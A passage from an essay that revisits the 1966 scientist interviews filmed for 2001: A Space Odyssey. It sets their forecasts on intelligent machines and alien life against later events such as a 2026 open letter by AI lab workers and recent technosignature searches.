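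Dyson expected biology to overtake electronics, but it hasn't yet. Electronic machines were proving theorems before anyone had grown an intelligent machine or greatly improved a human brain. His caution about side effects has held up better than his timetable, since it applies just as well to electronic intelligence, which he didn't believe in.

Dyson and Feinberg differed most sharply over whether people had a choice. Dyson had "no doubt whatever" that somebody would play the game of improving brains. Feinberg could imagine the human race deciding that it didn't want intelligent machines or "supermen" at all. He wasn't entirely consistent, because earlier in the interview he had said that people would redesign their own biology "sooner or later". He also conceded that, as far as he knew, mankind had never refused to do something really important once it became technically possible. Agriculture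 and industry had changed human life irreversibly, and both simply "came about".

Feinberg thought people could now see such decisions coming, "if only by twenty or thirty years", and so should at least think about whether they wanted to go ahead. Counting from 1966, that would have put the decision between 1986 and 1996, which was decades too early, so people had more time to think than he expected. Governments have also rejected some technologies since he spoke. Most countries have joined a treaty against biological weapons, and many have banned human cloning, although neither technology promised the sort of profits that AI does.

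In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi strongly endorsed the request and stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for later coordination and were not calling for a change of pace now.

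The letter's request is narrower than Feinberg's. He wanted people to ask whether to build intelligent machines at all, while the signatories were already building them and wanted some way to control the speed. They saw that the decision belongs to many rivals at once, which Feinberg missed when he spoke of "the human race" making up its mind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both do better by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't, though it can still stop for a while. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack had forced his company to pause its own training, and that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

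## What the interviewees said about alien intelligence

Caras went to the scientists mainly to ask about life elsewhere in the universe. Barnes wrote in 2005 that they "all agreed on the likelihood" of intelligent life on other worlds. He wrote this after naming Asimov, Mead, Whipple and Lovell, so he may have meant only those four, but most readers would take "all" to mean all 21.

In the eleven interviews on Scraps from the Loft, the speakers' views on alien intelligence varied. None of them argued that we are alone, but only Drake, who had carried out the first radio search for aliens, made a sustained case for intelligent life elsewhere. Morrison suspected that people would learn of another community some day, and Whipple was "sure" that somebody in the galaxy must have tried to travel between the stars. Shapley and Lamm thought there was probably life elsewhere, which need not be intelligent,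 and Durant expected people to discover either life or intelligence. Oparin expected something complex, but not necessarily anything he would call life. Feinberg, Heyden and Bernstein discussed aliens without saying whether they thought any existed. Dyson added "if they exist" when he discussed aliens, and was "very skeptical" that anyone would find positive evidence.

### Shapley's sum

Shapley put the number of stars at 10²⁰ or more, which is a one followed by twenty zeros. Even if only one star in a billion is suitable for life, he said, a tremendous number remain:

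10²⁰ × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹¹, or a hundred billion.

Agel printed Drake's figure for the number of stars as "one hundred million, million", or 10¹⁴. With Shapley's fraction, that would leave only 100,000 suitable stars. The figure is exactly a million times smaller than 10²⁰, so the typist probably dropped a "million". In *Genèse d'un film culte* (2018), Anne-Christine Loranger quotes a passage of narration from the original prologue that also includes Shapley's number.

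The weak part of the sum is "one in a billion", which Shapley chose because it sounded conservative, without any measurement to support it. The figure also covers only whether a star is suitable, and life still has to begin and become intelligent. Suppose that life begins at one suitable star in a million, and that intelligence follows in one in a million of those cases. Shapley's hundred billion stars would then produce 100,000 with life and an average of 0.1 civilisations. Our own existence doesn't rule this out, because anyone who does the sum must live on a planet where intelligence arose, however rare that is.

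Bernstein said in 1966 that astronomers already knew of planets comparable to Jupiter around other stars, but the claims of that time didn't hold up. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), planets around other stars were considered unwarranted speculation until a few decades ago, and more than 6,000 are now known. Drake was therefore right that planetary systems are common, but wrong that most stars are like the Sun. Most are red dwarfs, which are much smaller and dimmer.

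Nobody has a comparable count for life. Shapley thought chemists had nearly settled the matter when Stanley Miller passed electric discharges through methane, ammonia, water vapour and hydrogen for a week and found amino acids, the components of proteins. "We know the tricks of how it can be done," Shapley said. But Miller had made only some of the ingredients of life. Oparin went further than Shapley and called the origin of life "inevitable". He also said we have only "a single copy of the Book of Life", which is a good reason to doubt him, because we can't tell from one case whether life was inevitable or a fluke.

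### Whether evolution leads to intelligence

Drake argued that evolution on Earth had tried everything, including six legs, a hundred legs, wings and enormous bodies, and that only intelligence had developed continuously. He thought this was strong evidence that intelligence will appear wherever life evolves. Morrison agreed that intelligence was a successful way to survive, and he expected it to evolve wherever it could. He cautioned, however, that it "might be inevitable, but we do not know that."

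Morrison had the stronger argument. The trend Drake described is real in the line of animals that led to us, but most living things are still microbes and plants, which have survived without brains for a very long time. Drake attributed the trend to competition for limited food, but that competition favours anything that gets more food, which could as easily be deeper roots as a cleverer brain. As far as anyone can tell, only one species in the Earth's history has built a radio transmitter.

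Shapley offered an easier way to reach Drake's conclusion. He said intelligence was "just a matter of degree", since even an amoeba can tell what is edible from what isn't. If an amoeba counts as intelligent, intelligence probably exists wherever life does, but that doesn't make it more likely that we could talk with alien life.

Oparin was sure that complex and highly developed forms of matter existed elsewhere, but suggested that they might need a name other than "life" because they would differ in principle from life on Earth. He didn't hold to this distinction strictly, as he also allowed for "intelligent life of a new type". Shapley thought life needed liquid water. If Oparin was right, counting only places suitable for our kind of life could leave out most of the places where these forms exist.

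Bernstein came closest to connecting aliens with machines. He thought people could discuss extraterrestrial life scientifically only because biologists had blurred the distinction between living and non-living matter, which was also the point of his remark about machines made in test tubes. But none of the eleven interviewees suggested that the aliens themselves might be machines, although Kubrick told Kloman in 1968 that people generally thought advanced species became machines.

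### Far ahead or far behind

Morrison argued that aliens would almost never be at our level. Life on Earth is three or four billion years old, but animals that could change their surroundings extensively have existed for a few million years at most, about a thousandth of that time. There is no reason to expect evolution on other planets to run at the same speed. If it ran even a tenth faster or slower, the gap would be 300 or 400 million years, which Morrison put at a thousand times the life span of our species.

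If, for example, other civilisations' start dates were spread evenly over the 400 million years on either side of ours, the chance that a given one started within 10,000 years of us (roughly the age of farming) would be 20,000 in 800 million, or 1 in 40,000. Morrison concluded that of a dozen "patterns of intelligent life", half would be far ahead of us and half would be well behind or not yet intelligent.

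His illustration contains errors of arithmetic or transcription. He imagined that farming had begun 500,000 years ago and allowed up to 30,000 years for industry to follow. That leaves at least 470,000 years of industry, but the printed figure is 200,000. He also called the head start one percent of the history of life, when it is closer to a hundredth of one percent. The correct figures strengthen his argument, because they mean that an even smaller difference in pace would produce a huge lead.

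The even split between ahead and behind is less certain, because it assumes that the Earth is about average. Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that 75% of the stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life are older than the Sun, which would put more than half of civilisations ahead. Morrison's argument also covers only when civilisations begin. If they usually last 10,000 years, nearly all that started before us no longer exist.

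The others mostly agreed that aliens with a long head start would be hard to understand. Drake thought we couldn't predict what a civilisation a thousand years ahead of us could do, or perhaps even one a hundred years ahead. He repeated a comparison with a Neanderthal set down in a modern city. Feinberg expected that a race a million years ahead could do anything we can now think of that doesn't break the laws of nature, and perhaps some things that seem to break them. He said it might move its planets into a geometrical pattern and would probably redesign its own biology.

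### The empty sky

Dyson thought that people could "turn the galaxy upside down" within a million years if they wanted to. This is quick but not absurd. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a ship would have to travel at a tenth of the speed of light to cross it in that time. Dyson could easily imagine nuclear engines that reached a few percent of the speed of light, and he expected people to get much closer to the speed of light eventually. According to Vidal and colleagues, a civilisation travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed.

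So he found it "peculiar" that we see no sign of alien technology. Looking for a highly developed technological race should be like looking for life on Manhattan, because its members would have transformed everything around them. A Native American from four centuries ago who entered New York harbour might not understand the city, but he would notice it. The absence of such visible changes is a much harder puzzle than the absence of radio messages, because aliens could make them without wanting to talk to us, and a single ambitious civilisation would be enough.

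Morrison doubted that any civilisation moves planets around or encloses a sun in a shell. He thought creatures of roughly our size could "make a park out of a planet", but would never command much more energy than a few planets could supply. He admitted that he was being conservative, and did not explain why body size should limit a civilisation's energy.

Dyson himself had proposed the shell in 1960, suggesting that advanced civilisations might surround a star to collect its energy and that astronomers could look for the waste heat. Astronomers have now looked, and the results favour Morrison. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe two stars with suspicious extra heat and found that the heat came from galaxies far behind them. A companion paper, also called *Project Hephaistos* (2026), gives background galaxies as the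 leading explanation for all ten candidates picked from five million stars.

Feinberg answered that aliens may have visited before there were people to meet them. He said that humans in their present form have existed for only about one ten-thousandth of the Earth's history, or some 450,000 years. If aliens came once, at a random time, the chance that people were here is 1 in 10,000. Drake guessed that visits might happen "at best" once every ten thousand years, which would mean about 45 visits in those 450,000 years. But writing is only about 5,000 years old, so even at that rate there is about a three-in-five chance that nobody has come since people could record a visit.

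Feinberg's suggestion explains why recorded history has no alien visitors, but it is a weak explanation if visitors tend to stay. It doesn't explain Dyson's empty sky or settle whether visitors left anything behind. Drake expected them to leave an object that was plainly alien, and he called the lack of one the "prime evidence" against UFOs being spaceships. That is a fair argument against the frequent visits UFO believers claim, but it is weak evidence against a single visit long ago. Vidal and colleagues report an estimate that artefacts more than four million years old would be unlikely to turn up on Earth. Bernstein said remains on the Moon, however, should be extremely well preserved because there is almost no atmosphere to corrode them. Kubrick's astronauts find an alien artefact there.

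Bernstein's own explanation was gloomier. He thought the future of space travel lay in engines driven by controlled nuclear explosions, so a civilisation would learn to travel far and to destroy itself at about the same time. Perhaps, he thought, every civilisation that reached this point had failed to survive it. This is plausible only if there have been very few such civilisations or if almost none of them can escape the danger. If there had been a thousand, each with an independent 99% chance of destroying itself, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

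### Who would pay for a beacon?

Whipple attributed the lack of messages to the cost of transmitters. At the start of his interview in *The Making of Kubrick's 2001*, he said it was highly unlikely that aliens would spend huge resources on powerful transmitters "on the vague hope that somebody will answer", as people generally assumed, because any culture that survives must have some practical limits. He thought we might overhear signals sent between two inhabited planets of the same star if the Earth lay near the plane of their orbits, but he wasn't convinced that this was worth listening for.

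Morrison also thought sending was much harder than receiving, just as far fewer people own a powerful transmitter than a radio. He wanted us to listen for decades or centuries before we tried to send. He worried that everybody might be "waiting for the first word", though he thought it more likely that we were just amateurs. His timing argument makes the silence harder to explain than he allowed. We have only just invented radio, so nearly everyone else who has it should be far older than us and have finished listening long ago.

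The cost may be lower than Whipple feared. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft, 2026) cites a recent argument by B. Zuckerman that a nearby civilisation seeking contact would aim strong, continuous beams at a few hundred Earth-like planets. This would take far less power than broadcasting at the same strength in every direction. But the sender has to be close and curious enough to have picked out the Earth as a target.

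The interviewees disagreed about how much effort to put into searching for alien intelligence. Dyson complained that astronomers had so far watched only a couple of stars for about a month. He wanted the search to become routine because he was sceptical and thought the answer was important. Lovell said the search shouldn't distract astronomers from their real task, according to Gizmodo's *2001 Would Have Featured A Prologue Where Astronomers Debate Alien Life*.

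Dyson largely got his wish. Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?* recounts how the project, which began in 2015, spent ten years and $100 million on the search without finding aliens. Croft used a general radio survey of the sky, an approach Lovell would probably have liked, to check 210,191 stars. Only one had an unexplained radio source, which turned out not to be at the star. In September 2026, *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* (Starr, 2026) reported a narrow signal from the direction of the star K2-155 that had survived the first checks for interference, but said there were still no concrete signs of alien life. The signal's frequency, about 1,148 megahertz, is in the region Morrison had recommended because natural radio noise is lowest there.

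These results cover many stars but rule out only powerful transmitters. For the typical star, Croft could exclude a steady transmitter stronger than about 400 million watts per hertz, a measure of power at each radio frequency. The Earth's combined leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, so a civilisation like ours around one of those stars could have been a million times too faint to detect.

### Whether to answer

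Bernstein thought it naive to assume that aliens would be benign, with "philosopher-kings reigning in the cosmos". He credited Dyson with the point that we would first detect advanced technology, which does not make its owners kind. He felt our own civilisation was in many ways getting worse as it became more technological. He said a society hundreds of thousands of years old might have worked out its aggressions, but was just as likely to have blown itself up.

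Lamm drew the opposite conclusion from a civilisation's survival. He thought any civilisation that had lasted that long must have learned "certain secrets of social justice and harmony", which would be worth more to us than its technology. His argument is partly reasonable, because a society that can't control its own violence probably won't last. But its members could live together peacefully without being kind to strangers, and its wars could have ended because one side won them all.

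Heyden thought aliens might make excellent guides if they had never had an Adam and Eve who fell, because they would then lack our "darkened intellects" and weakened wills. Or they might have fallen as we did and need the same redemption. Neither he nor Lamm thought that discovering aliens would threaten religion. Heyden knew of no "eleventh commandment" against talking to them. Lamm cited the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who denied that man was the purpose of creation. He thought God might be in more direct contact with the inhabitants of another planet than with us, and he expected the discovery to make people humbler without humiliating them.

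Drake argued that we might as well answer a signal, whatever the aliens were like, because we already leak enough radio waves for them to find us. He acknowledged the fear that they might attack, or consider us "the finest beef animals they have ever discovered". The leakage sent before a reply will always arrive first, since both travel at the same speed. But leakage is much fainter than a message aimed at one star, so aliens who had missed it could still receive the reply. Drake shows that staying silent can't guarantee our safety, but it might still improve the odds.

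Morrison's argument was stronger. He said that doing physical damage across interstellar distances is so much harder than sending a signal that anyone capable of it must already know about us. He thought the signal itself was the best evidence that its senders wanted "intellectual contact". He asked whether you would be more likely to step on an ant that signalled to you or on ants that showed no such intelligence.

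This covers only physical damage. Morrison also expected a message from space to change how people think about almost everything, from moral philosophy to everyday practical matters. A change that large could presumably make some human thinking worse, even if no ship ever left the aliens' planet.

People also wouldn't have to reply to learn from the aliens. Heyden pointed out that a "hello" would take about four and a half years to reach even the nearest star, and the answer would take just as long to come back. Morrison expected communication to run only one way within a person's lifetime, and this didn't bother him. Europeans since the Renaissance have gained enormously from what the Greeks left, though they could never hope for an answer from Socrates or Pericles. By the same reasoning, people could get most of what Morrison hoped for just by listening, which makes replying less urgent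 than Drake thought.
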